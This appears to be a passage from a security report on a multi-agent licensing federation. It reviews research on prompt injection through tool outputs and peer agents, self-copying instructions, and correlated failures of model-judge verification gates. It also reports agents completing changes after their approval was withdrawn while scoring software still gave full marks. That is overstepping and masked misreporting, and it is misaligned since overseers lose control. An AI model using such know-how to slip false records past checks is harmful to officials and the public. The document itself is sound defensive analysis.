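Paul and Nandy ran the most detailed experiment on planted instructions across a whole pipeline and presented it at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their system analyses company filings. An orchestrator divides the work among agents that retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output.

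Paul and Nandy tried 14 attacks, with 50 prepared inputs for each. An attempt counted as a success if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope, such as leaking data or skipping a compliance check. They then added four defences, one at a time and together. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
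|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The column for tool outputs matters most to a federation because most partner material arrives as tool output. Poisoned documents succeeded most often, at 48%, followed by responses from outside services (44%), tool descriptions (42%) and unexpected changes to a record's fields (38%). With only 50 attempts each, these differences could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 48% is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The waste office therefore has no good reason to check documents more carefully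 than tool descriptions.

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. This comparison probably overstates the effectiveness of the defences, because the researchers had refined their inputs against the warnings in the agents' instructions but not against the four defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

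The reported figures are also not fully consistent. Weighted by the number of attacks, the bottom row of the table averages 3.2%, not 4.2%. Messages between agents had four attacks with 50 inputs each, so the reported rate of 1.2% implies 2.4 successes out of 200. The count should be a whole number even though Paul and Nandy used the highest rate among their three models for each attack. According to the paper, filters also sat at every agent boundary, yet filtering left the rate for messages between agents at exactly 31%.

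Paul and Nandy attribute the effect of signing to the fact that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. This would stop someone from inserting a false message into the channel. The waste office's intake agent could still read the haulier's text, write a misleading summary and sign it with its own key. The record of origin might help in that case, but only if the receiving agent or some fixed code acts on it.

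Limiting each agent's tools prevented every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%. This may be because such attacks can do their damage with tools that the agents are supposed to have, as the haulier's attack does.

The filter also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each message, a case with 15 messages between agents has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). An office that sent every flagged case to an official would need enough staff to handle them.

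### When another agent makes the request

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether models are less careful with requests from other agents. They gave 18 models the same harmful command by three routes: a user typed it, the agent found it in a poisoned document, or one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the tool to run it.

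Of the 18 models, 17 ran the command when a user typed it, 15 ran it from the document, and all 18 ran it when another agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the command in the document but ran it for another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The 100% figure counts a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once across six versions, with up to three runs of each. A model that complied only 10% of the time would still have an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18 independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The result therefore doesn't show how much more persuasive a peer is than a document.

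The second agent may have complied for reasons other than trust in its peer. Its sole job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and its own instructions contained little about security. It also received the command without the suspicious document that had surrounded it. If the missing document helps explain the compliance, the handoff is part of the problem, because it removes context that might have led the model to refuse. A red team can check this at the waste office by giving the assessment agent the same request with and without the original record.

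The models date from November 2024 to July 2025, which is old for this field. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models, but several studies have tested related questions.

In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents working on impossible tasks learned what other agents had done in the same position. Anthropic's Fable didn't treat this as permission, Google's Gemini treated it as a security matter, and OpenAI's Sol largely ignored it. This suggests newer models don't simply copy their peers. However, a report of what a peer did is different from a request from one, and Sol took forged authorisation more seriously than such reports.

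Newer models also differ greatly in how they handle planted text. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded on 9.5% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.3% with Gemini 3 Pro. Opus resisted 119 of the 132 attacks that worked on GPT-5.2. *AgentAudit* (2026) found a similar gap on e-mail injection, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90 out of 100 and GPT-5 received 30, the highest score possible after a critical failure. An office that switches models to save money could therefore lose much of its protection, even if it changes nothing else.

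But even Opus resisted far less when the planted text looked like an ordinary step in the work. In one of DTap's legal tasks, the file contained a request to send a draft to the opposing lawyer, supposedly because the client's agreement required it. The request is worded like any normal one, so to recognise the attack, the agent would have to know whether the agreement really contains such a term.

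*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) compared planted text with requests from real people who had no authority to make them. For example, a user asks an agent to set a particular password, and one of the user's contacts sends an email suggesting a different one. Across 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, such requests caused agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks they had previously completed. For the strongest models the share was 55%, higher than for any other hazard in the study, including planted text.

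These percentages come from single agents working with personal apps, so they don't carry over to a licensing office. Still, based on these results, training against obvious injections seems to leave agents exposed to polite requests from people they have reason to trust. In a federation, such a request could come from a clerk at the neighbouring authority who writes "please treat this matter as cleared". The waste office's tests should include sentences like that as well as text that looks like an attack.

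### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction is more dangerous if it also tells the agent to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to describe instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent within a multi-agent system. Earlier work on a worm called Morris II had shown similar copying between applications that use generative AI. Lee and Tiwari found that neither marking messages as coming from an agent nor older defences were enough on their own. An agent can also reword an instruction as it passes it on, so a filter that searches for known wording could miss the later versions.

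Studies from 2026 differ on how serious the threat from hostile inputs is. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that worms can spread across different agent platforms, and that an instruction's position in the material an agent reads affects whether it works. It also warns that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, which it presents as a reversal of older security models. But Biba's rule against reading lower-integrity data addressed much the same danger in the 1970s.

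Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Mind Viruses*. They put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one an idea to spread, such as a devotion to whale conservation or a belief that AI should dominate humans. A language model repeatedly rewrote the text expressing the idea to make it spread better. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

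The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models were among the most resistant, so an outside replication would be valuable.

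The researchers also tested different layouts. Few ideas spread when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to infect the rest. The waste office's agents also form a chain, which should limit the spread. However, the researchers had developed the texts in a system where every agent could message every other, and an attacker who wrote texts for a chain might do better.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Mind Viruses* tests whether an agent adopts and promotes an idea, which is much harder to achieve than getting an instruction through two handoffs to change one field. The haulier's attack doesn't need to copy itself, because the intake agent passes its false summary to the assessment agent as part of its normal work. A defence that stops self-copying text would not block this attack.

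### Defences and the failures they leave open

Warnings in the agents' instructions are the easiest defence to add. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, added about 500 tokens of security guidance to every agent in a coding assistant and report a dramatic improvement across more than 150 single-message attacks and 32 longer ones. Paul and Nandy's agents also had warnings, but after the researchers adapted their inputs to them, 43% of attacks through tool outputs worked. The office should include such guidance, but it also needs defences that don't depend on the model's judgement.

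The office can start with enrolment and authentication. Before a partner's agent may connect, the federation checks which organisation runs it, records its key and lists what it may send. Every later message needs a valid signature from an enrolled agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) counts registration and the vetting of outside tools among the foundations of safe agent networks. The office could also record a fingerprint of each approved tool description and stop using the tool if the text changes.

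This deals with impersonation unless someone steals a key. It leaves planted instructions and mismatched meanings open, because a genuine sender can transmit both.

A federation could also adjust an agent's permissions according to its record. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose short-lived permissions that lapse when an agent's trust score falls. For any one kind of check, the score settles at

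T = r / (r + w(1 − r)),

where r is the share of checks the agent passes and w is the extra weight given to a failure. With w = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This punishes careless agents fairly quickly. It does much less against a partner that is honest in 99 records and lies in the one that matters, which gets 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.03) ≈ 0.97 even if the checks catch the lie. Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme only in a numerical simulation, without language models.

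The next defence is to replace free text with typed fields that each accept only one kind of value. This leaves much less room for planted instructions, but the software also has to reject any field that isn't on the agreed list, or an attacker can add a new field containing a sentence. Typed fields don't prevent impersonation, since an impostor can fill them in too. They also don't prevent mismatched meanings, and can make them harder to notice, because a bare "18" looks more precise than a sentence about 18 crates.

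Some remarks will always need free text. The waste office could show these to officials but not to its agents. That would be safe but slow, and the agents could no longer use the remarks to sort cases.

If an agent has to read the remarks, it should have no power to act. Reid and colleagues describe a quarantined agent that paraphrases untrusted text for the others and holds no permissions, so an instruction that misleads it can't directly trigger an action. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for agents where people have already planted such text. CaMeL goes further because it keeps retrieved data from changing the program's control flow, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

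In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agent that read the hostile input couldn't run commands, but the attack still worked because that agent passed the command to another that could. Having the reading agent paraphrase its input may break up the attacker's exact wording, but the paraphrase can still contain the instruction. It is safer for the reading agent to return only short typed answers, such as "revocation in force: yes / no / unclear".

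Even a reader with no power to act can give a wrong answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent can ignore a document's instructions and still accept its false account of the facts. *Position, Role or Label?* reports that, in that paper's experiments, a note attributing a wrong answer to a source changed between 45% and 88% of originally correct answers for seven of eight models. The models accepted the wrong answer more often when the note sounded more authoritative. Using a powerless reader therefore solves only part of the planted-text problem and does not address impersonation or mismatched meanings.

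Taint labels can limit what a misled reader model affects, because fixed code can stop anything labelled as containing the applicant's text from settling a decision without an official. When records come from a partner organisation, the partner has to start the labelling. If a clerk at the neighbouring authority pastes the haulier's explanation into the remarks field without marking it, the waste office can't tell which text is the haulier's and has to treat the whole field as untrusted.

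Labels do not prevent impersonation, because an impostor can attach a false label unless authentication exposes the sender. A planted instruction can still mislead the reader, but code that enforces the label can stop the reader from committing a licence decision. Labels also do not resolve mismatched meanings: if the neighbouring authority's enrolled agent sends "closed" in a valid field with an accurate label, the office will still misread it unless the two authorities have compared what they mean by the word.

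## Sequential verification gates: the arithmetic and the experiments

If an agent misreads a partner's record, its draft still has to pass the verification gates before the commit. The usual argument for several gates is that their miss rates multiply, so if each gate misses one false record in ten, three gates should miss only one in a thousand. This is true only if the gates fail independently, which the waste office assumes (assumption 3). The office also assumes that the recorder writes exactly what the official approved (assumption 4) and that the official sees evidence from outside the agents (assumption 7).

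### What three gates are worth

Suppose each of the three gates misses 10% of false records. If they fail independently, the share that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose 30% of each gate's misses are common-cause, meaning that all three gates make the same mistake for the same reason. They might all read the neighbour's "closed" as good news, for example. These shared misses let 3% of false records through. The remaining misses, 7% for each gate, are still independent, so the total is

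0.03 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.0303, or about 3%.

Almost all of this comes from the shared misses. If the office bought better models and cut the independent misses from 7% to 1%, about 3% of false records would still pass. Physical safety systems have the same problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small common-cause contribution can dominate the failure rate. It suggests protection channels that rely on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. The waste office's equivalents would be different evidence, kinds of software and staff.

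The gap grows when someone can keep trying. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one false record gets through is

- 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% if the gates fail independently
- 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78% if 30% of their misses are common-cause.

If the office allowed only five attempts, the second figure would fall to about 14%. But a common-cause miss is also repeatable. If all three gates pass one record because they misread a word, they will probably pass other records with that word too.

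Every gate also stops some honest records. If each stops 5% of them independently, the three together stop 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Similarity between gates helps here. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that positively associated errors make it more likely that all the components fail together, but no more likely that at least one does. If 30% of the false stops had a common cause, the gates would stop about 12% of honest records instead of 14%. An office that judged its gates by complaints from honest firms could therefore prefer three similar gates, even though they provide worse protection.

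The 30% is an illustration. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) discusses a panel of nine model judges from seven families that carried about as much information as two independent votes. For reviewers who each miss 10% of false records, it calculates that this implies a common-cause share of up to about 46%. With a 46% share, about 4.6% of false records would pass three gates (0.046 + 0.054³).

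Each additional gate of the same kind catches a smaller share of the errors that reach it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains this by giving each error its own probability, α, of passing a gate, so the share of errors that pass k gates is the average of αᵏ. Errors that survive the first gate tend to have a high α, so the second gate passes a larger share of them. In Han's main example, the first gate passes 30% of errors, the second passes 51% of those that remain, and the third passes 62%. Together they pass about 9.5% of errors, compared with 0.3³ = 2.7% for independent gates. With five gates and half the initial drafts wrong, the share of wrong drafts among those accepted is 20 times what the independence assumption predicts.

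Han also shows that a long chain can do harm. If the average gate accepts 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, but some wrong drafts pass almost every time while few correct ones do, each further gate will eventually remove more correct drafts than wrong ones. Han used synthetic data, so these results show what correlated errors can do but not how strongly errors correlate in real gates.

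### Do gates miss the same cases?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on gates for agents' actions. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, and a correct gate would block 560 of them. One gate was fixed code with 174 text patterns. The other four, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, were language-model judges. The table shows two typical pairs.

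| Pair of gates | Each gate's misses | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed code and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Yang converts these results into a number of effective layers by asking how many independent gates of the same average quality would do as well:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate),

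where the average is the geometric mean. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3. For the mixed pair, ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1. Every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.6 gates on this count, including the pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model. A judge from a third company gave the same pattern.

The judges' result also fits the common-cause formula. Solving c + (0.105 − c)² = 0.052 gives c ≈ 0.049, so about 46% of each judge's misses would be shared. This doesn't prove that the models have a common flaw, because some dangerous actions are hard for any reviewer to recognise. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the link between judges, depending on the method. For the office, the false record gets through in either case, but a different model might fix a shared flaw, while a hard case probably needs better evidence.

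The good result for fixed code may not hold for new kinds of actions. Developers had tuned or patched the rules using two of the three sets of actions. On the third set, which covered areas such as cloud access and databases, the rules missed 52.9%. Nobody adapted their actions to the gates during the test, so an attacker who studied the rules could do much better.

A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other gates. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the fixed code's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but caught a few that such panels had missed. When the waste office compares products for gate 2, it should count how many false records each one catches that the other gates miss.

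Yang also found that in 50 of 112 batches the provider had served a different version of one judge's model than the one requested. In 36 of these, the only trace was a field in the record of each call. An office could choose two different models and later be running two closely related ones without knowing it. It should log the model version served for every verdict and repeat its tests when the version changes.

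### Whether a different provider helps

The obvious remedy is to buy gate 2's model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, provide the broadest evidence on how much difference this makes. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

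When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. After allowing for accuracy and other factors, having the same provider raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, so most of the agreement remained even when the models came from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so upgrading both gates to the best models available could make their errors more alike.

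These figures can't be read directly as the rate at which two gates miss the same false record. A gate can only pass or stop a draft, so two gates that are wrong about a false record always give the same wrong answer. The office needs to know how often both are wrong about the same record, which Kim and colleagues' main measure doesn't include. The measure does suggest that the errors come more from shared misconceptions than from random slips.

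Language models' errors are also correlated in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

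Unlike a vote, a chain of gates can let any single model stop a draft. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so such a chain might catch errors that a majority would approve. It would also stop some correct drafts, and someone would have to examine every case to which a single model objected.

Other studies give more reason to use different models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from several families selected correct answers by agreement more often than a model that checked its own candidates. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates, the panel did better on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the other. The largest gain in accuracy was from 63.3% to 83.3%. But the study compares a panel with self-checking, so it doesn't show how much one reviewer from another company would add.

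*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that one review by the same model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. The study used only one model at each level of ability, so the improvement may have come from the different model being a better reviewer. The figures also come from one of the more favourable pairings.

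The strongest evidence for diversity comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But low overlap does not prove independence. If overlap is the number of errors two models share divided by the number made by at least one of them, two independent gates that each miss 10% of records would both miss 1%, an overlap of 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 5%. With an overlap of 16.1%, both would miss about 2.8% of records, nearly three times the rate for independent gates.

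A different provider probably helps, but not enough to count as a full second gate. It may be better to choose a model by its behaviour than by its maker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how similarly models write. If two models write in similar patterns, a compressor needs little extra space to store their answers together. They measured this for 38 models on open-ended prompts, then checked how often pairs failed together on ten separate benchmarks. Shared failures, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 among the most different fifth. The method could help an office draw up a shortlist, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

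The decisive test uses the office's own cases. The office might give two candidate models the same 200 faulty drafts and find that each misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would share two of those misses on average. If they share ten, the second gate catches only half of the faulty drafts that the first misses, much less than its own 10% miss rate suggests.

Shared errors can also harm honest firms. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of the increase is fair, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But if several members of a federation use language models and one model misjudges an honest firm, the others may misjudge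 it too.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

If Gate 2's model resembles the assessment agent's, it may also judge the draft too generously. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

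Goel and colleagues corrected their measure of similarity for agreement due to chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If two models with that accuracy match in 91% of cases, their chance-corrected similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers used a refined version that also counts which wrong answer each model prefers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

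The preference also extends to other models from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, all now fairly old. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, though the researchers don't claim this caused the preference.

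Hiding which model wrote an answer is unlikely to remove the judge's bias. In tests on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doing so reduced the bias very little. Changing the marking guide didn't appear to be effective either. *UDA* (2025) reports judges that rated their own answers anywhere from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings, so an office can't assume that a particular model will be too lenient.

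Awuni and colleagues found a larger fault unrelated to model family. When they reversed the order of two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Gate 2 reviews only one draft at a time, but its verdict might still depend on whether the neighbour's revocation comes before or after the applicant's explanation in the file. The office can check by running the file in both orders.

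### Fixed code, models and people

Clark and Wilson's rule of separation of duties can apply to agents as well as people. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested it on an agent with access to a computer's files and commands. A planner drafts each action, and a gate of fixed code allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out the actions the gate allows, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't change the gate, its rules or the log.

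Jing tested eight designs on 313 cases, including honest tasks, disguised dangerous commands and changes made after approval. The table shows four of the designs, with attack figures based on 117 disguised commands and refusal figures based on 54 honest tasks.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
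| Full separation of duties | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full separation plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. It made the last large difference because it checks what an action reaches, which doesn't change when the wording of a command is disguised. The result supports using gates that rely on different signals. It also shows that dividing the roles produced only part of the headline improvement.

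The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran some of the attacks on the real sandbox, where 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had predicted a different five. All the tests ran on one Windows computer and excluded agents that work together. Jing cites the warning that separation of duties can fail if agents can route approvals through one another. The waste office would face this problem if an orchestrator could both write a draft and instruct gate 2 to accept it.

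The 11.1% is 6 of 54 honest tasks. In those six, two safeguards had different rules about which folders were allowed, so the gate approved actions that the sandbox then refused. A licensing office could easily make the same mistake. If gate 1 accepts tax certificates up to twelve months old and the recorder accepts only those under six months, some honest renewals will fail at the last step. Staff may then ask for exceptions, but the remedy is to make the two rules match.

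Jing compared the design with three models whose only safeguard was an instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. They let through between 89.8% and 100% of disguised attacks. However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. If a careful official answered those requests, far fewer attacks might get through. More generally, the models were inconsistent. Five runs of the same case gave the same decision only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

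Jing's tests also exposed four faults in the system's own code that a design review had missed. One fault made two types of request always fail, so the system looked strict when part of it was broken. Refusals therefore need testing as well as approvals.

Code must also check each individual call, which the agent software in Mellafe Zuvic's audit did not do by default. The fixed-code gate from the same study applies five rules in order. The policy must list the tool, values such as the account must be on the approved list, any payment must be within its limit, and the call must carry a key that prevents accidental repetition. Under the fifth rule, the gate refuses by default if any check fails or an error occurs.

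The waste office's recorder would similarly have to check whether this firm may receive this licence until this date. Mellafe Zuvic's gate passed all ten honest calls in its test, but ten cases are too few to show that it would rarely stop an honest call.

The three kinds of gate have different strengths:

| Gate | Best suited to | Typical failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Signatures, formats, limits and matching an approval to a case | Misses anything that no rule covers | Writing and updating rules |
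| Language model | Comparing a draft with reasons and remarks in the file | Shares mistakes with other models, and can change its answer | Fees, false stops and repeated testing |
| Person | Judging unusual cases and seeking outside evidence | Relies on a confident recommendation or runs out of time | Staff time and delay |

Each gate should do the work it does best. Code should decide whether a licence has expired, a model can point out that a draft ignores a paragraph in a court judgment, and an official can telephone the court. This removes some of the reasons the gates would fail together, but they still aren't independent if they all rely on the same false record.

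### Changes between the check and the write

A correct approval can become invalid before the recorder acts on it, which software engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the software did. For example, one product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. Binding the approval to a precise version would help in both situations, but only if the approval screen shows everything in that version.

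Jing measured the effect of such binding. When the executor checked that a file was byte-for-byte identical to the approved one, the system blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%. An approval must also work only once. An early version of the system allowed reuse and blocked 77.8% of attempts to replay an old approval, while the repaired version blocked 100%.

Binding keeps the case unchanged, but the facts behind the decision can still change. Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when this happens, using 18 tasks with local services. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model then completed a change it no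 longer had authority to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider refused some requests. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others often didn't use it. A partner that withdraws a record should therefore send a notice rather than expect agents to look for the change. But some agents will act before the notice arrives, so the recorder needs its own check.

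An ordinary performance score, such as an office's count of correctly completed cases, may hide the problem. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the first change. Four of the five models went ahead every time, and the official scoring software gave them full marks because the final database looked right.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is to check authority at the commit. The recorder needs a current approval for this exact action, the facts the approval depends on must still hold, and any earlier steps must be complete. The check and the write form one indivisible operation, so nothing can change between them. In the tests, the added check took less than a millisecond on average, out of about 50 milliseconds for the whole process.

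The recorder must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose one official approves version 7 of a case. The file then changes to version 8, and a second official approves that version but later withdraws the approval. If the recorder checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version, the version 7 approval passes the first check and the withdrawn one passes the second, even though no live approval covers version 8.

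In a federation, the recorder can't lock a partner's database while it writes. Santos-Grueiro suggests a short-lived reservation that one service issues for a single action. For example, the neighbouring authority might confirm that no revocation is in force and make the confirmation valid for 60 seconds. If each organisation's clock is within one second of the true time, the information could be at most 60 + 2 × 1 = 62 seconds old when the recorder uses it. That is probably acceptable for a licence, and far better than a copy from last week, but the neighbour would have to run a service to issue these confirmations.

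The protection depends on a complete list of conditions. If the office forgets to list "no revocation in force", the recorder will check everything on the list and still write a bad entry. The protection also depends on honest sources, so a false confirmation from the neighbour would pass. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the protected system made no unauthorised changes, but this was guaranteed because the system and the evaluation used the same rule.

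### The official as a gate

Many designs send doubtful cases to a person, and test results can depend heavily on how well that person is assumed to perform. In Yang's experiment, one judge asked for human review of 47 of the 560 actions that should not go ahead. Yang calculated every result twice, counting these referrals first as catches and then as misses, and five conclusions reversed between the two counts. Neither Yang nor Jing measured what a reviewer would have done, and Jing describes the human approval route as an unmeasured point of attack.

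Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, gives reason for caution. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which some participants did a simulated flight task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others did it without one. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

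The participants had the right evidence in front of them and still followed the aid. This suggests that assumption 7 is necessary but not sufficient, though a flight simulator is very different from a licensing office. Showing the neighbour's revocation notice beside the agents' draft may therefore not be enough. The office could ask the official to record the notice's contents before seeing the recommendation, then test whether this catches more errors.

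Earlier gates can also make the official's job harder by making false drafts rare. Suppose the office receives 1,000 records, of which 10 are false. Gates 1 and 2 each miss 10% of the false ones, with 30% of the misses common-cause, and each stops 5% of the honest ones. On average, about 893 honest drafts and 0.35 false ones reach the official, so roughly one draft in 2,600 is false. An official who handles 20 drafts a day would see a false one about every six months. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so a high rate of correct approvals is very little evidence of careful checking. The office could learn more by occasionally including test drafts with known errors.

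Reviewers' time also limits how many cases a human gate can check. If it takes ten minutes to compare a draft with the original records, one official can check 48 in an eight-hour day without a break. If 120 arrive, at least 72 will get a shorter look or wait until later. The design still includes a human gate for every case, but the agents and gate 2 effectively decide most of them. Reid and colleagues list this among the failures that concern them, describing oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

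At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about how to respond to this pressure, according to MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, then report back.

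Neither official presented data, and both positions have weaknesses. Requiring a person at every step can lead officials to approve steps they have no time to consider. A report after the event may come too late for a public register, because the neighbouring authority could already have reinstated the haulier. The waste office could instead time each review according to the consequences of a mistake. Staff could review requests for missing papers afterwards, because a mistaken request is easy to withdraw. For a new licence or the removal of a revocation, an official should check the original evidence before the commit, and the office should accept only as many such cases each day as its officials can read properly.

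## Experiments on shared records and agent memory

If a false draft passes every gate, the recorder writes it to the shared register, where the mistake is much harder to contain. A wrong answer in a chat window misleads one person, who may still have the source at hand. A false register entry stays until somebody changes it. Partners act on it because they trust the register, and agents that read it a year later never see the letter it was based on. The waste office assumes that existing records are safe to read (assumption 5) and that its logs let staff trace and undo a bad write (assumption 6). Recent experiments provide a good deal of evidence on assumption 5 and much less on assumption 6.

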